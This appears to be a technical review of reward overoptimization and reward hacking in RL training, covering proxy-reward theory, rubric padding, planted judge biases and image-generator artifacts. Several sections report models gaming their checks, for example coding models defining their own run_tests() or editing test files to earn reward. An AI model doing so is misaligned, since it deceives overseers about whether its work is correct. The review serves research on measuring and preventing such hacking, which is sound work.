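If the noise in the reward model's score varies as much as the true reward, an output that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true reward of 4. Half of each gain in score is real, so quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must cause the fall. They think the main cause is that optimization pushes the policy toward outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

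Aouad and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by asking how much a given amount of preference data can possibly achieve. In their theoretical model, a policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within $K$ nats of its starting point can improve the gold reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards among responses and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. This bound grows with the square root of KL until the data run out of information, and then it is flat. It doesn't turn down. In the construction that shows how much of this gain is achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, and no amount of optimization makes quality fall. In this model, at least, overoptimization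 needs a proxy that makes poorer use of its data than it could.

Aouad and colleagues tested the role of data by training proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ from 600 to 300,000, and recording the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ did significantly better for the larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly in either case, since 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The tests used best-of-n and an idealized version of RL that reweights a fixed set of responses, so they don't show whether a real training run follows the same law.

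### Other shapes the curve can take

The mathematics in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) allows four shapes for the quality curve under best-of-n and similar methods, although the paper describes the rise and fall as inevitable. If all the outputs a model might give to a prompt are lined up from the lowest proxy score to the highest, best-of-n with a larger n picks from further along the line. How quality changes with n depends on whether the true reward rises or falls along the line, particularly at its two ends.

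| Shape as n grows | True reward at the low-scoring end | True reward at the high-scoring end |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises | rises |
| Rise, then fall | rises | falls |
| Fall, then rise | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

The hump therefore requires a proxy that can tell bad outputs from decent ones but misjudges the highest-scoring ones. Many other flaws don't cause a decline. For example, Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that gives every output the same number of extra points is inaccurate but still ranks outputs perfectly. The formulas behind the table also treat n as a continuous number, so a hump can peak below n = 1, in which case a developer would see only the decline.

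The curve can turn more than once even when the true reward has upper and lower limits, although Khalaf and colleagues also state that it can't. Suppose an output has a true reward of 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.30 at n = 1 and 0.39 at n = 2. It falls to 0.03 at n = 20, climbs to 0.70 at n = 2,500 and is practically zero at n = 100,000. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a developer can't assume that the first peak is the highest.

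A proxy that is wrong about only a small share of outputs can still do a lot of damage. Khalaf and colleagues tested a proxy that matched the true reward exactly except among the top 5% of outputs, where higher proxy scores went with lower quality. They compared best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with a softer rule that didn't always keep the top-scoring output. From about n = 50, the softer rule earned about 10% more true reward.

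These results concern selection from a fixed model. An RL run can improve for hundreds of steps on outputs that the proxy ranks accurately and then reach outputs that the proxy ranks inaccurately.

### When rare errors are enormous

The smooth curve also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They consider *heavy-tailed* errors, where the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

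Suppose a policy gives probability $1/t$ to outputs whose error exceeds $t$, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its average proxy reward by roughly 1 to 1.5 points. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the original policy for a heavy-tailed error, which originally exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a light-tailed error, which originally exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

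| Error threshold $t$ | Share of outputs that exploit the error | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get the same gain in proxy reward with less KL divergence by exploiting larger and rarer errors, so a KL penalty barely discourages this. The proxy reward rises sharply, but the average true reward stays about where it started instead of rising, peaking and slowly falling, because nearly all outputs are the same as before.

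With light tails, a limit on KL also limits how far the proxy can rise. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Heavy tails therefore distinguish their catastrophic case from the smooth curve. But light tails alone don't produce a decline, so Kwa and colleagues infer that the error is not independent of the true reward in the runs that Gao and colleagues measured, and that the outputs with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad ones.

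Even if a proxy's errors cancel out on average at each level of quality, selecting for ever higher scores may not bring unlimited gains in quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs, but makes errors in both directions about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs that the proxy overrates.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. Scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous for one of the models. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would increase KL by more than 13 nats and the reward by less than 0.03 points. The evidence therefore favors light tails, though a stronger search might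 find larger errors, and other reward models may behave differently. The proof also shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the reward and KL than to find one of them. The heavy-tailed case cannot occur if the reward has fixed limits, such as a rubric score between 0% and 100%.

### What a slow decline reads like

Excessive length is the most familiar symptom. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Answers can grow by a sentence at a time, so quality can decline gradually without any single answer looking broken. The extra sentence may even have been useful early in training.

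Rubrics encourage more elaborate padding. One medical question in the data that Yang and colleagues used asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The answer is mostly between 1 and 4, and two sentences would serve a parent well. But the rubric has 16 criteria, including ones that reward a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy trained on this rubric gets a higher reward by adding all three, even though another criterion is brevity.

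After enough training, structure starts to replace content. Late in training on the full rubric, Yang and colleagues found answers made up largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which the weaker judge still credited. At step 600, it accepted 89.5% of the criteria on the science benchmark, while the stronger judge accepted 46.0%. The weaker judge accepted 43.4% of all criteria over the stronger judge's rejection, and the reverse happened for 0.1%. Yang and colleagues call this overclaiming. A reader would see a heading for a comparison or a discussion of limitations, with little underneath.

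The model trained with half the criteria removed did much better on this kind of content. It met 55.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, against 41.9% for the model trained on the full rubric. On medical questions, the biggest difference was in taking the patient's context into account, at 44.0% against 31.3%. Clear communication hardly differed, at 35.9% against 35.4%, so a fluent, well-organized answer can hide much of the loss.

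Wording can drift in the same way. Wahi reports that an automatic prompt revision copied vocabulary that a judge favored. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Hedging could spread similarly. If a judge takes off points for confident mistakes but not for vague answers, adding "may" or "in some cases" protects the score, and answers gradually become less useful as these phrases accumulate.

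Correcting for one flaw in the preference data doesn't necessarily stop the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO and found that the win rate still peaked and fell as KL increased, possibly more sharply. They also found that length explained more of the preferences learned by small models and by models under tight KL limits. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good examples from bad ones. Length is often that feature, but a policy that can no longer gain from it can still exploit the other flaws in the data.

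## Why do shortcuts in language-model training stay rare and then spread quickly?

A shortcut is a specific behavior that earns proxy reward without doing the task, such as a coding model replacing the tests that are supposed to check its program. An output usually either contains a shortcut or doesn't, whereas padding, hedging and similar habits make outputs worse a little at a time. In many training runs, a shortcut stays too rare to notice for a hundred steps or more, then spreads to most outputs within a few dozen steps. Steady reinforcement can produce this pattern by itself, even though it looks as if something changed just before the shortcut spread.

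### A simple growth model

The model below is an illustration, and real runs depart from it in several ways. Suppose a share $p$ of outputs contain the shortcut, and training reinforces it at a constant rate $k$. The log-odds of the shortcut then rise by $k$ at every step:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + kt$$

The shortcut reaches half of all outputs when its log-odds reach zero, which takes $\ln((1-p_0)/p_0)/k$ steps. The log-odds are −2.2 at a share of 10% and 2.2 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes about $4.4/k$ steps. The table is for a shortcut that starts in one output in 10,000, with $k = 0.05$.

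| Step | Share of outputs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 140 | 10% |
| 184 | 50% |
| 228 | 90% |

Someone who read 50 outputs at step 100 would have a nearly 50% chance of seeing no examples of the shortcut. Its share then rises from 10% to 90% in 88 steps, although the training pressure has been constant since the first step. If quality falls in proportion to the shortcut's share, $w$ is 88 steps, or about 9% of a 1,000-step run.

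If the shortcut is ten times rarer at the start, the takeover begins 46 steps later but takes just as long. Halving $k$ doubles both the time before the takeover and the length of the takeover.

The smooth curve is least realistic at the beginning. If each training step samples 256 outputs, a shortcut that makes up 0.01% of outputs appears about once every 39 steps. Training can't reinforce the shortcut until the policy produces an example, so when the growth starts depends on chance. This helps explain why reward hacking starts at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe.

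*Steering RL Training* describes an open coding environment where a rare shortcut reliably spreads during training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solves LeetCode programming problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. A deliberate loophole lets the model define its own run_tests(), which then replaces the real one. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of outputs, or roughly one output in every four batches of 256. Within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run without a countermeasure. The trained models hacked 79% of the time on evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but still defined their own tests.

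A value of $k$ near 0.08 would reproduce this timing, but a single onset can't test the model, because some value of $k$ will always fit it. Testing the model requires measuring the shortcut's share at several points in the same run.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang and colleagues provide such measurements for rubric-based training. They built CHERRL, an environment that plants a known bias in an LLM judge, and trained Qwen3-4B in it with GRPO. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and this score serves as the gold reward. Another judge checks for a single planted feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The rubric score plus any bonus is the proxy reward. The planted features were certain words, a warm closing tone, praise of the model's own answer and a rigid three-part format. The team tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions,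 eight settings in all.

Their onset rule requires two conditions to hold at the same step. The average gap between the proxy and gold rewards must reach a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the feature must appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the outputs with a proxy score of 0.99 or more. The team smooths both measures over five steps, finds the onset for all 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most common result. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of outputs receive the bonus. Both measures therefore track how far the shortcut has spread, and both can reach their thresholds without a drop in quality.

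The planted feature took over in six of the eight settings.

| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Span across thresholds (steps) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 68 | 11 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Words | 91 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 46 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 142 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 14 | 0.53 |

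The medical run with planted words fits the growth model closely once the words start to spread. They reached 20% of outputs at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111, so their log-odds rose by about 0.10 per step in both intervals. In a repeat with double the bonus, the log-odds rose by about 0.09 per step in both intervals. With a bonus of 0.3, the fit is worse, because the rate fell from 0.08 in the first interval to 0.05 in the second.

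The model fits the early steps, when the planted phrase was rare, less well. Extending the line backward from step 93 at the same rate gives a starting share of about one output in 40,000. But Wang and colleagues found enough examples of the phrase, a closing of the "feel free" kind, in the first 30 steps to measure how it related to answer quality. That would hardly be possible at such a low share, so the phrase's log-odds probably rose more slowly at first.

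In five of the six runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception, the three-part format, shows that a shortcut can also spread gradually. Its share took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. Its log-odds rose by about 0.004 per step, and at that rate going from 10% to 90% would take over 1,100 steps.

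Wang and colleagues think the format spread slowly because Qwen3-4B has trouble producing it. When they asked the model directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. A failed attempt earns no bonus, so the explanation is plausible, though it is based on one slow run.

### Why some biases take longer to find

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in onset by the odds ratio in the table, which compares how often a feature appears in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A good answer is one that the first judge scores above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means no relationship. At a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of poor answers contained self-praise, 5.6% of good answers would. Training that favors good answers then discourages self-praise, and the bonus has to overcome that effect.

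Across the six runs, a lower odds ratio generally went with a later onset, but the pattern did not hold when the bonus size changed. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the medical words had a lower odds ratio than the instruction format, yet their onset came more than 180 steps earlier. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relationship held at every bonus size. The comparison is complicated because onset depends on both when the policy finds a feature and how fast the feature spreads. The format, for example, had reached 20% of outputs by step 171, but its onset came at step 301.

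Neither the warm tone on instruction tasks nor the three-part format on medical questions spread. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare and might have spread with longer training. This is consistent with the growth model, in which a shortcut that starts in one output in a million with $k = 0.02$ would need about 690 steps to reach half of outputs. But if a feature lowered the rubric score by more than the bonus added, $k$ would be negative and longer training would not make the feature spread. A flat curve can't distinguish this case from one in which the feature is growing but still too rare to see.

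A shortcut can take over without leaving the model worse than it was before training. The medical runs with planted words or tone ended slightly above the starting score of 42.8, at 44.4 and 43.2, although training without any bias reached 47.4. The self-praise runs did leave the model worse, with its score falling from 42.8 to 36.1 on the medical benchmark and from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following one.

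### Does the starting frequency predict the onset?

If the growth model were complete, a developer could estimate the danger by counting how often a shortcut appears before training. Jessica Li's experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) give this idea some support. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using one word. Each word had its own training run. The last column gives the average value of $k$ needed to produce the observed wait.

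| Word | Share before training | Steps to half of outputs | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

Rarer words took longer. A constant $k$ fits the two most common words, but the implied $k$ is much lower for the rest. Below about 1%, the table on the whole shows the wait growing faster, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening there. Chance is one likely reason, because with 128 outputs per step, "Tuesday" would at first appear about once every five steps. The low starting shares are also uncertain, since they match one, two and three occurrences in 640 outputs.

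The words also differ in how well they suit a story set in a forest. "Copper" fits easily into a phrase like "copper key", but the model had to write different stories to include "Tuesday", and the word "iron" became 20 percentage points more common as it did so. Some of the extra delay may come from this poor fit rather than from rarity.

Li concludes that no shortcut is rare enough to be safe, but the experiment shows this only for a word that appears in about one story in 600. Many possible exploits are far rarer.

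Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, directly changed models' tendency to cheat before reinforcement learning. The models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also cheat by editing the test file or by changing the numbers or the target. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated.

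In a more controlled test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating between 5%, 10% and 20%. In all three small models, cheating took off later with 5% than with the higher shares. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share changed only the timing, and every version ended near 80% cheating, much as the growth model predicts. But Qwen2.5-3B leveled off near 19% after the 5% mixture and at about 45% to 52% after the others. A growth model with constant $k$ can't produce these plateaus, because its curve always continues toward 100%.

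Deng and colleagues place much less weight on the starting frequency. In their coding runs, one policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset. They also studied a loophole that gave full reward to any program that passed the examples shown in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those examples, genuine but mistaken attempts were fairly common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

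The two positions are compatible. In the growth model, the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting share and is inversely proportional to the growth rate $k$. Halving $k$ from 0.05 to 0.025 adds 184 steps, the same delay as making the shortcut 10,000 times rarer. Starting frequency can therefore help rank shortcuts that grow at similar rates, but it is little help in comparing shortcuts or training recipes with different rates.

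### What sets the growth rate

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a growth rate for training with an automatic checker. They divide outputs into correct answers, hacks that the checker wrongly accepts, and rejected answers. If $a$ is the share of outputs that the checker accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, then under idealized training without sampling noise

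$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a(1-a)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the directions of weight change that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The last term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay fixed, so hacks can speed up their own spread. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers.

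Leakage matters because a rare shortcut has difficulty spreading without it. In the simplest case, the policy assigns a probability to each of three kinds of output, with one adjustable parameter for each. The bracket then reduces to $2q - 1$, so hacks gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted outputs, and any smaller share shrinks.

A language model can use the same shortcut on many problems. The same fake run_tests() works on every coding problem, while a correct program solves only one, so rewarding the fake on one prompt makes it more likely on hundreds of others. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected on a set of about 750 coding problems. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer hacking from one problem to the next.

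Correct answers can also spread the shortcut. Some outputs in *Steering RL Training* solved the problem but also defined their own tests, so rewarding the solution reinforces both behaviors. In one experiment, a perfect monitor removed every full hack from the training updates. Attempts to replace the tests still became more frequent, and the final models hacked 0.9% of the time, compared with about 0% when the monitor imposed a penalty instead. The effect is small, but none of it can come from directly reinforcing full hacks.

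The growth rate also depends on what else the policy could improve. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the model wrote short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas", with a hidden reward for the word "silver".

| How the visible rules counted | Visible score | Steps until half of outputs said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | Perfect from the start | 47 |
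| Any one rule is enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Improved from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Improved from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The shortcut spread fastest when the visible rules were either impossible to satisfy or already satisfied. If every output in a GRPO group gets the same visible score, only the hidden word can make their rewards differ. Forbidding the letter "v" also helped the shortcut spread, even though the hidden word, "silver", contains a "v", because the ban limited the model's score on the visible task. Li reports only one figure per setting, so the smaller gaps, such as 47 against 51, may be noise.

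### Simulating a run before training

SimHack, a simulator built by Deng and colleagues, replaces the constant $k$ with a rate learned from real runs. The team collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 training recipes. With the same starting policy, the onset of hacking shifted with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt. More outputs per prompt could make hacking start earlier, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But the number of prompts per step stayed the same, so the policy also learned from more outputs at every step, which may also explain the earlier onset.

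Putting easy problems first, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. This agrees with the experiments on "silver".

SimHack doesn't contain a language model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that an output will be correct, a hack or something else, and then repeats the following steps:

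1. It selects the prompts that the recipe would use and draws outcomes for each one at random.
2. It gives each outcome a GRPO advantage.
3. It updates the log-odds of correct answers and hacks, including those for prompts outside the current batch. Fitted parameters determine how strongly an outcome on one prompt affects the others.

The team fitted these parameters to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model 100 times each and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. The simulator ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

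The 11.3% average error for SimHack is slightly too low because it includes one recipe, with a low learning rate, that has an error of exactly zero for both methods. Its runs probably never reached the onset, since the team records the final step in such cases. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. The ten small runs needed to fit the simulator took about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so it saves computing time when there are many recipes to compare. It requires the same pool of prompts and a detector that already recognizes the hack, so developers couldn't use it to predict the onset of a shortcut that nobody has discovered.

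### Hacks that retreat and return

Some runs don't follow a single S-shaped curve. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that hacking rose, fell and then rose again in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, as they trained on LeetCode problems. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models. While hacking fell, the models went back to trying to solve the problems. They had first hacked by rewriting the tests' assertions, but when hacking returned, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed.

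A total hacking rate can include several shortcuts that spread at different rates. One that often fails may die out while a more reliable one is still too rare to detect. A developer who watched only the total could mistake this drop for a recovery.

### When the judge changes with the policy

In all these experiments, the reward rule stays the same while the policy changes. In *self-rewarding* training, the reward changes too. The model writes several answers, judges them and trains on its own preferences, and the updated model judges the next round. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this process fails, with GPT-5 as the trusted judge.

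The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task, where 89.9% of its answers were acceptable and its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. They then lowered the initial agreement by reversing some of the correct verdicts.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in acceptable answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (unaltered) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| about 76% | −6.1 points |
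| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Zhu and colleagues call the range of judge accuracy from about 81% to 72% a phase-transition region. Results do go from improvement to serious decline over this fairly small range, but they worsen steadily across it instead of jumping at one point. The range is different for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, whose share of acceptable answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds even with unaltered verdicts, while agreement with GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 44.4%.

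A control experiment separates the harm done by bad verdicts from the harm done by a worsening judge. It compares a policy that judges itself as it trains with one judged by a frozen copy of the original model. Both versions shared the same first round. With an initial agreement of 72.1%, quality then fell by a further 12.8 points when the model judged itself, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. With an initial agreement of 17.0%, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the later damage came from the feedback between policy and judge. When a model judges itself, the same weights do both jobs, so training on wrong verdicts can make the next verdicts worse.

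In the growth model, $k$ is no longer constant, because the judge may overrate bad answers more as they spread. We can't tell from these experiments whether quality collapses within a few steps, because the team measured it only once per round and each round contains many updates. Over longer training, quality kept declining from round to round. In one six-round test, Zhu and colleagues added prompt prefixes that led the model to overrate its answers, and 25.6% of its answers were acceptable by the end.

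## Which image defects build up slowly and which appear suddenly?

Color, lighting and background detail can all change by small amounts, so they can worsen gradually over hundreds of training steps as an image generator is optimized. Oversaturation has also appeared suddenly, in runs that trained on a popular human-preference score. Distorted objects and extra limbs appear under many rewards, but the experiments don't show when they begin.

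### How a generator learns from a score

Many image generators start with random noise and remove a little of it at each of a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) treats each step as an action by the policy, and a reward model scores only the finished image. With GRPO, the finished image's advantage applies to every step that produced it. If an image scores well above the other images generated from the same prompt, training makes all of its steps more likely, including any that introduced a defect such as a sixth finger.

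Janus-Pro, the generator that Hong and colleagues trained, instead generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. But it also receives only a single score for the whole image, after the image is finished.

### One generator under different rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of three rewards. The first, HPS, predicts human preferences. The second uses Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check for the objects named in the prompt. The third, ORM, uses a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also tried HPS and the detector together.

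When the detector or ORM was the reward, its score rose steadily while measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality declined. The shift to simpler scenes under these rewards can easily be gradual, because the detector will still find a dog in a park after the picture loses a bench, then the trees, then the texture of the grass.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a study of video generators, measured how little a prompt-matching reward responds to the background. The researchers damaged small regions of 200 clips and calculated how strongly the reward's gradient concentrated on the damage, where 1 is the level expected by chance. A reward based on questions about the caption scored 2.34 for damage to something the caption mentioned, but only 1.05 for damage to a background it left out. A reward like this barely penalizes a generator for defects in such backgrounds.

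In the HPS run, by contrast, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose for the first 1,200 steps while the images matched their prompts less and less well. Hong and colleagues left the later steps, when the metrics collapsed, off their plots, so we can't calculate the width $w$ of the collapse. It is also unclear whether the HPS score itself fell. A fall would suggest ordinary instability rather than reward hacking. The run with both rewards was more stable, but its images were still oversaturated.

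### Artifacts that the rewards miss

Structural artifacts appeared in every run, including warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether reward models detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a flawed image for the same prompt. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half right.

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
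|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing would usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57% on this task, so HPS is no better than chance and Aesthetic Score is slightly worse. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the flawed image higher (0.290) than the clean one (0.227).

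The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, so these two rewards mostly neither reinforce nor discourage artifacts. Hong and colleagues' benchmark results only partly support their description of artifacts as a loophole that the policy exploits. The table below shows GPT-4o's ratings of the realism of each model's images, from 0 to 1. The "added" columns show results when training also used ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues designed to penalize artifacts.

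| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, ArtifactReward added | 7B model | 7B, ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The smaller model's images became more realistic under every reward, so many of its artifacts may be left over from a weak starting model. In the larger model, training with HPS or the detector alone reduced realism, while ORM and the combined reward increased it without reducing the artifacts.

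ArtifactReward uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model, prompted with a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues started with a one-line question and had a program rewrite it repeatedly in response to the model's mistakes on about 200 labeled images. If those images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy measured on the pairs is too high.

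Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every setting but lowered aesthetic ratings wherever HPS was part of the reward. In the smaller model trained with HPS, for example, the rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated color. ArtifactReward scores the flawed image higher in about one pair out of five, so a policy could probably exploit it too with enough training.

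### A slow drift and a sudden collapse

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, observed both a gradual and a sudden failure in the same generator, FLUX.1-dev, which they trained with GRPO on groups of eight images. When the reward came from UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model that scores images, the score rose quickly and the images gradually took on an unnaturally dark style. When it came from HPSv2, the images suddenly became severely oversaturated at around step 160, even though the HPSv2 score kept rising.

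Other automatic measures also missed much of the damage. After training on HPSv2, the generator's score on UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow their prompts, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. But its PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score ratings all rose slightly, although none was part of the training reward. The generator trained on UnifiedReward improved on all of these measures, so its dark drift is evident only in the images. Wang and colleagues show both failures through sample images rather than a measured quality curve, so step 160 is roughly where the damage becomes obvious, and color may have been building up for some time before that.

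The timing also depends on the setup. The collapse under HPS came after about 1,200 steps in Janus-Pro, compared with about 160 for HPSv2 in FLUX.1-dev.

*E-GRPO* (2026) also reports oversaturated images when HPS is the only reward. To counter this, the team added a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The generator still sometimes added human faces or figures where they didn't belong, such as in a picture of a jellyfish asleep in a space station pod. A face is either present or absent, so this defect could spread as quickly as a coding shortcut, but *E-GRPO* doesn't report how its frequency changed during training.

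### Does a narrow spread of scores cause the collapse?

Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's scores, because reward models often give very similar scores to similar images. Let $\Delta r_i$ be the difference between image $i$'s score and the group average, and let $g_i$ be the change in the weights that would make image $i$ more likely. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the update from a group of $G$ images is

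$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\Delta r_i}{\sigma}\, g_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Delta r_i\, g_i\right)$$

Wang and colleagues conclude that the update size is proportional to $1/\sigma$. They argue that when $\sigma$ is small, trivial differences become large advantages and push the policy to extremes. They call this an *illusory advantage*. HPSv2 scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward scores, which would fit the earlier collapse.

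A numerical example shows what the division does.

| Scores | $\sigma$ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.22 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

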